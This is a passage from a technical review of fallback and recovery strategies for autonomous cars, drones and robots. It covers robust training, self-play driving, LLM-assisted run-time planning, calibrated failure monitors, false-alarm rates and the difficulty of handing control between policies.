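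To keep the archive manageable, however, AutoQD then reduces the comparison to a few numbers that capture the largest variations among good policies, which may not be the ones that matter after a surprise. Two crossings might differ greatly in how they accelerate and only slightly in how close they pass to the first car, but that small difference could decide whether the agent crashes. AutoQD therefore removes much of the guesswork about what varies, but which variations matter still depends on the failure.

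### Trials that a car cannot afford

SMERL and Intelligent Trial and Error choose a policy by trying several in the changed environment. A walking robot can often stumble and try again, but a car that tries the wrong policy in the middle of a turn can crash.

Trials are also a poor way to detect rare failures. Suppose the sensors have degraded, so the fast crossing now fails 20% of the time and the slow one 1%. A car that tried each once would have about a 21% chance of at least one collision. In the other 79% of cases, both crossings would succeed and the fast one would earn a higher reward because it takes less time.

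Even for robots that can survive mistakes, a brief trial may be misleading. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) studied a simulated six-legged robot that could not return to its starting position between trials. Each trial lasted 0.75 seconds, with a possible extension. Kim's method used earlier simulations with damaged legs to predict how each of 24 gaits would perform over a longer period.

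Over 108 tests, this method's rate of very poor outcomes was 27.8 percentage points lower than that of a simpler method based on Intelligent Trial and Error, and 17.6 points lower than that of a robot that did not adapt. The simpler method's rate was therefore about 10 points higher than that of not adapting. The simpler method was not a reproduction of Cully and colleagues' system, and the tests used one simulated robot, but the result shows that switching gaits on the basis of a short trial can be worse than keeping the original gait.

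Some agents can undo a failed attempt. *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive of instructions that give a language-model agent different planning styles. When the agent stops making progress on a simulated transport task, the system returns it to its last checkpoint and switches to a distinctly different style. The researchers report that this method succeeded more often and was more efficient than the planners they compared it with. It suits simulated or digital tasks in which the system can restore an earlier state, but not driving, because a car that has entered a junction cannot go back to the moment before.

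A car therefore has to choose its policy before it knows how well either will work. Lecerf and colleagues left this choice for later work, in which a planner chooses between the policies by simulating what each would do. Such a planner needs a model of the environment, and after a surprise that model may be wrong too.

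## Relying on one robust policy or on a plan made at run time

An agent with several stored policies has to notice a problem, choose a policy and switch to it, and it can make a mistake at each step. Some researchers therefore train one policy on so many kinds of problems that it should never need to be replaced. Others think no fallback prepared in advance can suit an event nobody imagined, so they have a general-purpose AI model work out a response when a problem occurs.

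### Training in many environments at once

In domain randomisation, engineers change the simulator from run to run, for example by varying the friction or the sensor noise, and train a single policy on all the versions. Let $\xi$ be one setting of these features, $p(\xi)$ the distribution from which the simulator draws it, and $J_\xi(\pi)$ the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in that setting. Training looks for

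$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big],$$

the policy with the best average over all settings.

Suppose that in the earlier left-turn example, with the same figures for expected loss, the sensors give blurred position estimates in one training run out of ten.

| What the policy does | Clear conditions | Blurred conditions | Average in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always crosses fast | 0.5 | 20 | 2.45 |
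| Always crosses slowly | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Crosses slowly only when estimates are blurred | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 |

If a policy's observations don't reveal whether its estimates are blurred, it learns to cross fast, unless more than about 13% of training runs are blurred, in which case it learns to cross slowly. If its observations do reveal the blur, it learns both crossings and when to use each. This is the best argument for a single policy. It already contains the fallback's behaviour, needs no separate trigger, and has been trained from the states it reaches, so no hand-off starts it in an unfamiliar one.

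Randomisation can also prepare a policy for a world that its simulator models only roughly. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) varied how strongly each simulated car responded to steering and acceleration, by up to 10% either way, without giving the policy the values. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a simulator where cars respond in a more complex way.

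### Training against an adversary

An average gives little weight to rare settings. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues addressed this in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), known as RARL, by training a second agent to disturb the first. If the robot's policy $\pi$ chooses actions $a_t$ and the adversary's policy $\nu$ chooses disturbances $b_t$, such as pushes on the robot's body, the objective is

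$$\max_\pi\;\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big].$$

Training alternates between the robot, which learns to cope with the current adversary, and the adversary, which learns to exploit the robot's remaining weaknesses. Engineers don't have to list the difficult disturbances, but they still decide what the adversary can do and how strongly it can act.

The choice of disturbances affects what the policy learns. An adversary that could blur the position estimates in the left turn would do so in every run, so the policy would get no practice in clear conditions. If the adversary could also move the oncoming cars, it would make every crossing unsafe, and the policy would learn never to turn. The choice of disturbances probably also explains why adversarial training did not help with obstacles in the comparison with SMERL, since pushing a robot teaches it little about obstacles.

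### Self-play driving

In self-play, the other road users are copies of the policy being trained. They get in the way as they pursue their own goals, but unlike an adversary, they don't try to cause crashes. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving policy this way in a simulator called Gigaflow (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). The simulated cars covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The run cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million km.

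The simulator gives each road user a random size and random reward weights, so some drive cautiously and a few drive against traffic. Up to 5% of them occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The policy has access to its own reward weights but not anyone else's, so it has to handle drivers it cannot predict.

Without further training, the policy outperformed specialised planners on three driving benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax). It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, all of which the researchers attributed to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that it had caused, and could have avoided, only five. Most of the others began with the vehicle already in a collision or involved simulated cars that behaved badly, for example by swerving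 into it. These results are strong, but real drivers swerve too, and a policy that left more room might have avoided some of the collisions.

In a longer simulated test, the policy averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. This figure is not comparable to the roughly 829,000 km that American drivers average per police-reported crash, because every car in the test used the same policy, with settings that put safety first and less random disturbance than in training. The test therefore measures how well copies of the policy drive among one another, rather than how well the policy handles unexpected events.

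The policy also behaved as if it had contingency plans, although nobody had written any and no trigger selected them. It overtook a car that stopped unexpectedly and changed lanes when another car cut in. It turned around with a three-point turn or by driving around the block, depending on the traffic.

Later systems use more realistic streets and sensors. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on real street maps and lets it drive without a fallback planner. The policy is the first fully learned one to rank first on both val14, a nuPlan test of mostly routine driving, and InterPlan, which contains rarer and more interactive situations. It also learned to drive on the left without explicit supervision.

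Both systems give the policy positions and speeds instead of camera images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on simple rendered images and then adapted its perception to real camera data. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, it completed 79% of the route on average in easy scenarios but only 33% in hard ones. Its overall average was 50.1%, almost the same as the 49.8% for a similar planner trained on human driving. Self-play made human examples unnecessary, but the policy was still far from robust enough to do without a fallback.

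### Who chooses the variety

Gigaflow includes inattentive drivers because its designers thought of them, but Wu and colleagues point out that it has no construction zones, crashed vehicles or jaywalking pedestrians. They added these to their own simulator, which is still limited to the hazards they thought to include. *SHRED* (2026) raises a similar concern that all of Gigaflow's road users share one set of vehicle dynamics, so its pedestrians move like very small vehicles.

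Supporters of a single policy can reply that large-scale training produces situations nobody listed. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance at each step occurs about a thousand times in a training run of a trillion steps. Many of these events are combinations, such as a driver who brakes for no reason beside a broken traffic light. The policy may also handle a new cause if its effect resembles something in training. Gigaflow supports this argument, because a policy trained on variants of eight synthetic maps drove well on real maps with imperfect sensor data.

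However long a policy trains, it cannot practise for events that its simulator cannot produce. For example, Sisask and colleagues trained their policy with perfect observations, so it never practised with a position estimate that was several metres off. They acknowledge that they must add hidden objects and detection errors before the policy can drive on real streets.

More training also may not help if the other drivers are always the same. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports collision rates of 0.38% in training scenes and 0.44% in new ones, so new streets made little difference. Unfamiliar drivers are harder to handle. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained policies for 100 billion steps. The policies caused almost no collisions among copies of themselves, but about ten times as many or more among cars that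 followed a standard rule-based traffic model. The collision rate with those cars did not fall steadily as training continued.

Distelzweig and colleagues accept that Gigaflow's random reward weights largely solve this problem by exposing the policy to many driving styles. But the method needs enormous amounts of training, and engineers still have to choose the distribution of weights. Training at scale therefore seems to help a policy learn from varied driving styles without producing that variety itself.

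Policies that learn only from each other can also settle on their own conventions. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. A human driver on the side road would not expect this. The researchers suggest adding some human driving data, as *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) does.

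### A second planner returns

Distelzweig and colleagues' own solution combines two planners. A rule-based planner proposes 15 trajectories at each step, and the self-play policy takes over only if all 15 are unacceptable. The table gives scores out of 100 in traffic that follows the rule-based model.

| Planner | Highly interactive scenarios | Random scenarios | nuPlan val14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 24.1 | 63.9 | 92.1 |
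| Self-play policy only | 45.1 | 58.1 | 67.2 |
| Rules first, then self-play policy | 57.1 | 69.1 | 92.5 |

This reverses the Simplex architecture, where the simple controller backs up the complex one. Here the rules handle routine driving, and the learned policy takes over when the car has to negotiate with other traffic. The combination was clearly better in interactive traffic, but this does not prove that every learned policy needs a second controller. Two months later, TerraZero ranked first on val14 without one.

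### A fast alarm and a slow planner

Some situations call for general knowledge that driving or flying practice does not provide. Suppose a delivery drone finds a crowd on its landing pad. A stored emergency landing procedure could bring it down among the people. A language model could infer that it should land somewhere else, but large models are slow.

Rohan Sinha and colleagues (2024) propose a two-stage solution in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. A fast check uses a language model to convert a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with lists from ordinary operation. If the scene is unusual, a slower and more capable model assesses whether the anomaly matters and which fallback to use.

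Meanwhile, a controller keeps all the fallbacks available, using a form of the branching model predictive control described earlier. Let $a^0$ be the planned actions for the normal task and $a^i$ those for fallback $i$, and let $K$ be the largest number of time steps that the slow model may need. In simplified form, the controller requires

$$a_t^0=a_t^i,\qquad a_{t+k}^i=a_{t+k}^j\ \text{ for } 0\le k\le K,\qquad s_{t+N}^i\in\mathcal{R}_i$$

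for all fallbacks $i$ and $j$, where $\mathcal{R}_i$ is the safe region in which fallback $i$ ends. The shared first action means that the normal plan never cuts off the fallbacks. After an alarm, the robot can follow one sequence of actions while it waits, and it can still reach every safe region when the answer arrives.

For example, a drone that flies at 10 m/s and waits up to three seconds for a model to choose a landing place may travel 30 metres in that time. Its course must therefore keep every landing place within reach for those 30 metres. A slower model would force the drone to fly more slowly or give up some landing places, even on flights where nothing goes wrong.

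Sinha and colleagues found that their fast check detected anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned through each scene, even when the check used a fairly small language model. The safety argument holds only if the alarm goes off, the slow model answers within $K$ steps, and engineers have specified suitable fallbacks. Because the slow model chooses among prepared options, the method only partly answers the objection that a stored fallback may not fit the situation.

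### FORTRESS

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Milan Ganai and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that looks for its own fallback options. During normal operation, models that interpret images and text occasionally identify places where the robot could go in an emergency and anticipate ways it might fail. When a monitor detects trouble, a fast planner computes a route to one of these places that avoids areas made unsafe by what they contain, such as a group of people.

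This moves most of the slow reasoning to times when the robot does not need to act quickly. Ganai and colleagues report that FORTRESS judged safety more accurately than slow reasoning models queried at run time, on synthetic tests and on data from a four-legged robot. It also made navigation safer and planning more successful in simulation and on a real quadrotor.

FORTRESS removes the need to write fallbacks by hand, but it still stores a recent list of safe places and likely failures. This list suits the surroundings much better than one made at the design stage. It may still be wrong if the scene changes after the last update, or if the models did not predict the kind of failure that occurs.

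### A rover that composes its own repairs

In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a language model to compose new repairs from a rover's existing skills. In one simulated mission, a failed module makes a breaker trip again after every reset, and the spare listed in the inventory doesn't work either. The remaining good modules are in live power units, and removing one does permanent damage to its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes to get. Conventional space software would try the reset three times and then wait for a new procedure.

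Engineers cannot check such a repair before launch, so the rover's software checks each action as the model proposes it. The software records every condition that an action depends on as true, false or unknown. Only trusted starting facts and physical measurements count as knowledge. The inventory and the language model's own statements do not. The rule is

$$\text{allow } a \text{ if}\;\begin{cases}\text{no precondition of } a \text{ is known to be false,} & a \text{ reversible,}\\ \text{every precondition of } a \text{ is known to be true,} & a \text{ irreversible.}\end{cases}$$

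The rover may therefore reach for a spare without knowing whether it is there, because it loses only time if the shelf is empty. Before it removes a module from a live unit, it must confirm every condition, including that it has permission. If a condition is unknown, the rover takes the quickest measurements that would settle it, such as a 5.7-second reading of a serial plate. If it cannot settle the condition in time, it stops and waits.

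Huang and colleagues prove that, if the measurements are correct, the rover never takes an irreversible action whose precondition is false, however bad the planner or the inventory. In 58 full simulations, the language model or the researchers proposed 23 irreversible actions with unconfirmed preconditions. The software blocked all 23, and the rover took no hazardous action. Under a more permissive rule, which allows any action not known to be impossible, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous.

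### Missions with hidden causes

In six of the 16 missions, the rover's formal task model does not include the cause of the fault. For example, nothing in it connects a closed radiator shutter with overheating, so it cannot represent why a reset fails. The rover completed all 18 standard runs of these missions. In one run, it replaced a failed battery and the unit then overheated. The language model had the rover open the shutter, wait three minutes and reset the breaker, all after Earth had dropped below the horizon.

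The formal model did not include the causes of the faults, but the language model received some information about them in text, along with the condition of spare parts. The missions therefore tested whether the language model could turn this information into a working repair, more than whether it could diagnose the faults.

The table compares the rover with two conventional systems, PLEXIL and EUROPA. PLEXIL follows written procedures. EUROPA plans within a model that engineers wrote, then uses PLEXIL to carry out the plan.

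| Missions | Language-model planner | PLEXIL | EUROPA with PLEXIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (7) | 19 of 21 runs | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Contingency (6) | 17 of 18 runs | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Two faults in sequence (1) | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Wrong inventory (2) | 5 of 6 runs | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The stored procedures worked well on the tasks they covered, and they took less than half as long for routine deliveries. After engineers had seen the six contingencies and revised the systems, PLEXIL completed four and EUROPA all six. The revisions took about 39 minutes for PLEXIL and almost four hours for EUROPA. The language model's main advantage is therefore at the first occurrence of a new fault, before anyone has had a chance to write a procedure.

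The simulation makes the language model look faster than it is, because the researchers stopped the mission clock while it was planning. A typical planner call took 16 seconds, and the calls in a typical run added up to 744 seconds. The median mission time in the non-routine missions was 991 seconds, so including the planning time would make a typical run roughly 75% longer. In most missions, the last chance to ask Earth for permission came after about 617 seconds, and a slower rover might miss it. The delay would not make an action unsafe under the rule, but it could prevent a repair.

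The proof also depends on engineers correctly identifying which actions are irreversible. They listed two: removing a module from a live unit and handing over cargo. They counted picking things up and putting them down as reversible, but in five of the 58 runs an item ended up on the ground, where the rover could not retrieve it. The proof still held in these runs, but the mission failed. A longer list would make the rover check more often, and some accidents would still be hard to foresee.

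Measurement errors were a smaller problem. About 0.7% of the rover's sensor readings were wrong. In separate simulations, hazardous actions occurred only when the error rate reached 5%, and then in two of 1,000 trials. Those simulations assumed that errors were independent, but dust on a camera could make many readings wrong at once.

Zheng and colleagues observe that methods for handling anomalies outside the training data rely mostly on testing instead of formal guarantees. The lunar system goes further by proving that certain actions are safe, but whether it finds a repair for a hidden fault still has to be tested.

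### Simulators that make actions fail

Researchers can also test run-time planning by making ordinary actions fail at random. *DualTHOR* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a household simulator for two-armed humanoid robots in which picking up a cup of coffee succeeds 80% of the time, spills the coffee 10% of the time and breaks the mug 10% of the time. The robot sees the result and can change its plan. In most earlier simulators, actions always have their intended result.

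If a task required ten actions with these odds, the robot would finish without a mishap only about 11% of the time, so its success would depend largely on its ability to replan. The models that the researchers tested in 2025 coped poorly with unexpected results and had trouble coordinating two arms. The test is useful for measuring recovery but weak for measuring how models handle unfamiliar failures, because the designers chose the possible failures and spilled coffee appears many times in the human writing used to train models.

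### A safe place to wait

Run-time planners still need a safe option available before a failure occurs. Sinha and colleagues' robot keeps known safe regions within reach, FORTRESS has recently identified places to go, and the lunar rover can stop. Stopping suits the rover because delay rarely causes damage, although a unit may overheat or Earth may drop below the horizon while the rover waits.

A car has much less time. At 20 m/s, it would travel about 320 metres during one typical call to the lunar planner. If it braked at 4 m/s², it would stop in five seconds and then wait another eleven for the answer. In the left turn, it might spend those eleven seconds stopped across the oncoming lane. A language model could help the car decide how to continue after a stop, but the car needs a prepared response for the first few seconds.

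## Deciding when to switch and training for the hand-off

A prepared response helps only if the car starts it in time and from a state where the response can still work. People who prefer a single robust policy doubt that an agent can do this reliably.

### Simulating each policy before choosing

The hierarchical controller that Lecerf and colleagues built for the left turn simulates both policies and uses the safer one. The ego vehicle's uncertainty is about other drivers. An aggressive driver ignores the ego vehicle, while a cooperative one slows to a very low speed when the ego vehicle nears the junction but never quite stops. Let $\mu$ be a list with one type for each oncoming driver. At every time step, the controller does the following:

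1. It draws $n$ possible lists, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_n$, from its current belief about the drivers.
2. It simulates each policy $\pi$ with each list and records $C(\pi,\mu_i)=1$ for a collision and 0 otherwise.
3. It chooses the policy with the lowest estimated chance of failure, $\frac1n\sum_i C(\pi,\mu_i)$.
4. It carries out one action from that policy, observes the traffic and updates its belief.

The belief starts with both types equally likely for each driver. The controller then compares the driver's observed speed with the speed its model predicts for each type, and rules out a type if the difference exceeds a set tolerance. Suppose the model predicts 20 m/s for an aggressive driver and 14 m/s for a cooperative one, with a tolerance of 2 m/s. An observed speed of 19 m/s rules out the cooperative type. A speed of 17 m/s rules out both, which leaves the controller no type to simulate. An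 engineer could use this as a sign that the driver is an unknown type, but the published algorithm has no such step.

The rule in step 3 compares only collision risk and does not account for the fallback's worse performance. If the fast crossing fails in one simulation out of 200 and the slow one in none, the controller takes the slow one, however much time it loses. When neither fails, the two tie, and the controller saves time only if it breaks ties in favour of the primary policy.

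Simulation starts from the car's present state, so unlike other triggers, it also tests whether the fallback can still succeed from there. However, it needs a model of how other road users will behave.

### Learning to estimate risk

In Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, a neural network learns to estimate the risk directly. Let $c_t=1$ if the agent breaks a safety constraint at step $t$, for example by hitting a wall, and 0 otherwise. A run ends at the first violation. The network estimates

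$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\,c_{t+k}\Big],$$

the chance of a future violation, with distant violations counting for less. If the action that the primary policy proposes has a risk above a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, a recovery policy acts instead. This resembles the switching filter described earlier, with a learned risk in place of a stopping margin.

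The discount factor limits how early the trigger can act. The researchers used $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.8$ and a threshold of 0.3 in one navigation task. With these settings, a collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk of $0.8^5=0.33$, which triggers the recovery policy. At six steps, the risk is 0.26, which is below the threshold. A higher discount factor gives an earlier warning, but the researchers found that raising it too far made safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart.

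In simulation, the method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next-best method, and about three times as many on a real surgical robot. It did so by learning from examples of violations. For a task in which a robot arm had to extract a block without toppling others, the initial data contained 20,000 steps, 363 of which were violations. The researchers produced such examples deliberately, so the results are good evidence of how well the method handles failures that someone knows how to stage, but much weaker evidence of how well it handles failures that look different.

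### Disagreement between networks

Engineers can also look for unfamiliar situations without collecting examples of failure. They train several networks, known as an ensemble, on the same data but from different random starting points. The networks usually agree on familiar inputs, because the data determine the answer, and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. The agent can be fairly confident if five networks place the first oncoming car between 39 and 41 metres away, but it should be cautious if their estimates range from 28 to 55 metres.

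This method can fail because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If fog makes all five networks place the car at 50 metres when it is at 40, they agree and no alarm sounds.

A related method samples several actions from one policy in the same situation and measures how much they vary. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm, with eight samples at a time. The monitor raised false alarms in only 2.3% of successful runs, but stopping and restarting after each alarm still had a slightly higher estimated cost than ignoring the alarms.

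### Calibrating an alarm

Disagreement and other measures of unfamiliarity tend to rise when perception fails, but they carry no guarantee. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) shows how to add one. Its main example is a simulated aircraft that taxis down a runway and estimates its position with a camera. The perception network was trained on images taken on clear mornings, so rain or snow can make the aircraft run off the runway. The fallback is to brake to a stop, which doesn't require the camera.

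The alarm uses a second network that reconstructs each camera image. It reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so a large reconstruction error suggests a fault. To choose the alarm threshold, the researchers recorded runs in which they knew the aircraft's true position. They noted the reconstruction error when the position estimate was first off by more than the controller could tolerate, which was 1.3 metres sideways or 7 degrees in heading. They set the threshold so that only a chosen share $\delta$ of these reconstruction errors would fall below it.

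If the recordings contain $n$ faults, the chance of missing a fault in operation is at most

$$\delta+\frac{1}{n+1}+\mathrm{TV}(P,P').$$

The last term, the total variation distance, measures how far the faults in operation, $P'$, differ from the recorded ones, $P$. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. With 99 recorded faults, $\delta=0.05$ and unchanged conditions, the alarm misses at most 6% of faults. At a distance of 0.3, the limit rises to 36%. For a fault unlike any in the recordings, the distance can be 1, in which case the formula gives no guarantee.

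Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The share of missed faults stayed within the limit, and false alarms were close to zero even when the limit was 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs in which it braked would otherwise have ended in failure. This is strong evidence that calibration works when the test weather comes from the same mix as the calibration weather. Calibration requires examples of faults, at least 100 for a limit of 1% and at least 10,000 for a limit of 0.01%.

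### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose one time step in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 95% of dangerous steps but also raises an alarm on 1% of safe ones. In 10,000 steps, it produces on average 0.95 real alarms and about 100 false ones. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.0001}{0.95\times 0.0001+0.01\times 0.9999}\approx 0.0094,$$

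or about one in 106. At ten steps per second, the car would have about six false alarms a minute.

In the earlier break-even example, switching was worthwhile only if the primary policy's chance of failure exceeded 0.03. A single alarm raises that chance to at most 0.0094, so the car should carry on. Detecting every failure would barely help, because only one alarm in 101 would be real. Engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.3% to reach the break-even point.

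The car could instead wait for two alarms in a row. If the errors on successive steps were independent, about 47% of such double alarms would be real. But successive camera images are almost identical, so a shadow that caused one false alarm would probably cause a second, and waiting also uses up time. It may be better to respond to a weak alarm with a mild action, such as easing off the accelerator, and to make the full switch only on stronger evidence.

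Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how common false alarms could be before stopping and restarting a robot arm after every alarm became worse than ignoring the alarms. One of their policies failed in 13.7% of runs. For that policy, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could raise false alarms in only about 3% of successful runs. The limit was 1% for a real monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm stopped moving. The researchers had tuned this monitor for a 5% false-alarm rate and it reached 7.25% in the test, so ignoring its alarms was better than acting on them.

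These limits are strict partly because every failed run in the study timed out, so stopping early saved only time, while a false alarm meant a restart and another attempt. A collision is far worse than a timeout, so many more false alarms are acceptable in a car for each real one. But dangerous moments are also much rarer for a car than failed runs were for the robot arm, which pushes the limit back down.

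### Alarms that come too late

A correct alarm can be useless if the robot can no longer recover. To find out which states were recoverable, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the complete state of the simulated robot every few steps and restarted from each saved state many times. In some restarts, the policy continued as before. In others, the robot first carried out a scripted recovery, in which it paused, released any object and backed away. The researchers counted a state as recoverable if they estimated that the robot would succeed from there at least half the time.

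Of one policy's 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a state from which the policy could have recovered by continuing. With the scripted recovery also available, 34 runs contained a recoverable state, and the last chance to recover typically came around step 64 of 220. The monitor that waited for the arm to stop moving raised its alarm at step 133 on average among the failures it detected. A random alarm would also have come too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, so the main problem may be that the chance to recover ends early, rather than that the monitor is unusually slow.

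The scripted recovery did not always help. When the researchers added strong noise to the same policy's actions, 51 of 87 failed runs contained a state from which the policy could recover by continuing, but only 41 contained one from which it could recover by using the script. A fallback that helps one policy can therefore be less effective for another than letting it continue.

Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. They tested a recovery policy that learns its actions directly and one that plans with a learned model.

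| Task | Direct recovery policy in control | Planning recovery policy in control |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Extracting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Extracting a block near a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Avoiding obstacles with a real robot | 0% | Not tested |

In the first two tasks, the trigger nearly always acted before a violation, but the recovery policy could not prevent it. On the real robot, the trigger missed the danger every time. The high percentages could mean either that the recovery policy was poor or that it took over too late, because the researchers counted late triggers as recovery failures.

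Common tests can also make late alarms look good. In many robot experiments, a successful run stops when the robot completes the task, while a failed one continues to a time limit. A clock that always raises an alarm after a certain number of steps will therefore identify many failures without looking at the robot. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared such a clock with FIPER, a published monitor, using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes that trigger no alarm. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks, and on one it scored 97% against FIPER's 71%. On a score that rewards early alarms, the clock was never significantly better. Engineers should therefore choose triggers using a measure that includes timing.

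One way to gain time is to assess an action before the robot takes it. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the situation that a proposed action will lead to and the risk of failure there. Another way is to combine monitors. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that monitoring for both sudden inconsistencies in a robot's actions and slow progress on the task allows earlier and more reliable intervention than monitoring for either alone. But if either monitor can trigger the fallback, false alarms add up, so two independent monitors that each have a false-alarm rate of 1% have a combined rate of almost 2%.

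### Switching back and forth

An agent that chooses a policy again at every step may alternate between policies. Suppose the fast crossing requires the car to accelerate at 2 m/s² and the slow one requires it to brake at 2 m/s². If the estimated risks are nearly equal and small errors change which is lower at each step, the car alternately accelerates and brakes, so its speed stays roughly the same. Either policy would be safe if followed throughout, but the alternating car arrives too late to pass ahead of the first oncoming car and too early to use the gap behind it, so it collides.

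The usual engineering remedy is to require stronger evidence for returning to the primary policy than for leaving it. For example, the car might switch to the fallback when the estimated risk exceeds 0.03 and return only when the risk falls below 0.01. A minimum time between switches has a similar effect. Both remedies keep the car in the slower fallback policy for longer after a false alarm.

Sinha and colleagues' system avoids alternating between policies because it never returns to normal operation after an alarm. This suits an aircraft that can wait on a runway, but it means a single false alarm ends the trip. The left-turn controller has no rule against alternating, and its simulations assume that the car will follow one policy to the end of the turn, so they don't show what happens if it keeps switching.

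### Choosing the branching time online

A planner that prepares several branches has to predict its branching time, which is when it will be able to tell the possible futures apart. This time depends on the situation, so a fixed value is often wrong. In the earlier cut-in example, suppose the other car accelerates sideways at 1 m/s², moving half a metre in the first second and two metres in the first two seconds. If the ego vehicle's sensors can reliably detect a movement of half a metre, the planner can set the branching time to one second, and the vehicle can hold its speed until then. If fog prevents the sensors from detecting movements smaller than two metres, the branching time is two seconds and the vehicle has to start braking gently at once. A planner that kept the clear-weather value would drive too fast in the fog.

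The planner also needs a confidence threshold above which it treats the other driver's choice as settled. Zheng and colleagues mention 0.95 as an illustration. Below the threshold, the planner keeps both responses available. Suppose the initial chance of a cut-in is 10%, and each observation is twice as likely under the driver's true intention as under the alternative. The planner then needs eight observations to confirm a cut-in but only two to rule one out.

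This makes it much easier to drop the precaution than to confirm the danger. A cut-in with a 4% chance of happening would be treated as ruled out, even though the break-even chance in the earlier example was 3%. It would be better to set separate thresholds based on how harmful each mistake would be, with a stricter one for ruling out the cut-in.

### Why a hand-off can fail

Even with a perfect trigger, a switch fails if the fallback can't handle the state in which it takes over. Lecerf illustrates this with a maze that has one starting tile and two exits. From the starting tile, the primary policy learns the shortest path to the blue exit, and the fallback learns a path to the red one. If the agent is already partway to the blue exit when it finds that exit blocked, it may be on a tile from which the fallback never learned to reach the red exit. The agent can switch successfully only on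 tiles that both policies have learned to handle.

The gap arises from how agents learn. They try many random actions early in training but later concentrate on the paths that work. If one action in a hundred is random, the chance of five random actions in a row is one in ten billion, so the fallback rarely strays far from its own path. The penalty for imitation described earlier widens the gap by pushing the fallback away from the states in which it may have to take over.

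A car's momentum adds to the difficulty. In the simulated left turn, the ego vehicle starts about 100 metres from the junction. The table shows how hard it would have to brake to stop in time if the primary policy first accelerated at 2 m/s². The car can brake at 4 m/s² at most.

| Time before the hand-off | Speed | Distance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 100 m | 2.0 m/s² |
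| 1 s | 22 m/s | 79 m | 3.1 m/s² |
| 2 s | 24 m/s | 56 m | 5.1 m/s² |

A fallback that always started at the beginning would never need to brake harder than 2 m/s² to stop in time. If it started after one second, it could still stop in time, but only if it had learned to brake harder. After two seconds, it could not stop in time however it was trained.

### Starting the fallback where the primary has been

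To prepare the fallback for hand-offs, Lecerf and colleagues changed where its training runs begin. They started half the runs in the normal way and half in states drawn from a replay buffer, which stores the primary policy's recent experiences during training. A smaller share of buffer starts made the fallback worse at taking over, while a larger share made training less stable. They drew only states from before the junction, since switching after it would be pointless. To keep the scores comparable, they also gave the fallback the rewards the primary policy had collected on the way to each state. Lecerf had first considered starting from random states anywhere, but the replay buffer gives more practice in the states where a hand-off is likely.

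Engineers can also restrict the primary policy so that a fallback stays available. Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that has to land if its camera fails, but must not land on a road. As the drone approaches the road, their planner keeps the landing area on the near side within reach. The drone slows down and crosses only once the planner has found a fallback route to the far side. With a planner that looked for a landing place only after the camera failed, the drone crashed onto the road.

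Restricting the primary policy makes every trip slower, but it prevents hand-offs from which the fallback cannot recover, such as the one after two seconds in the table. Training the fallback on more states doesn't slow trips, though it helps only when recovery is still possible. An agent could reasonably use both methods.

### Results for five controllers

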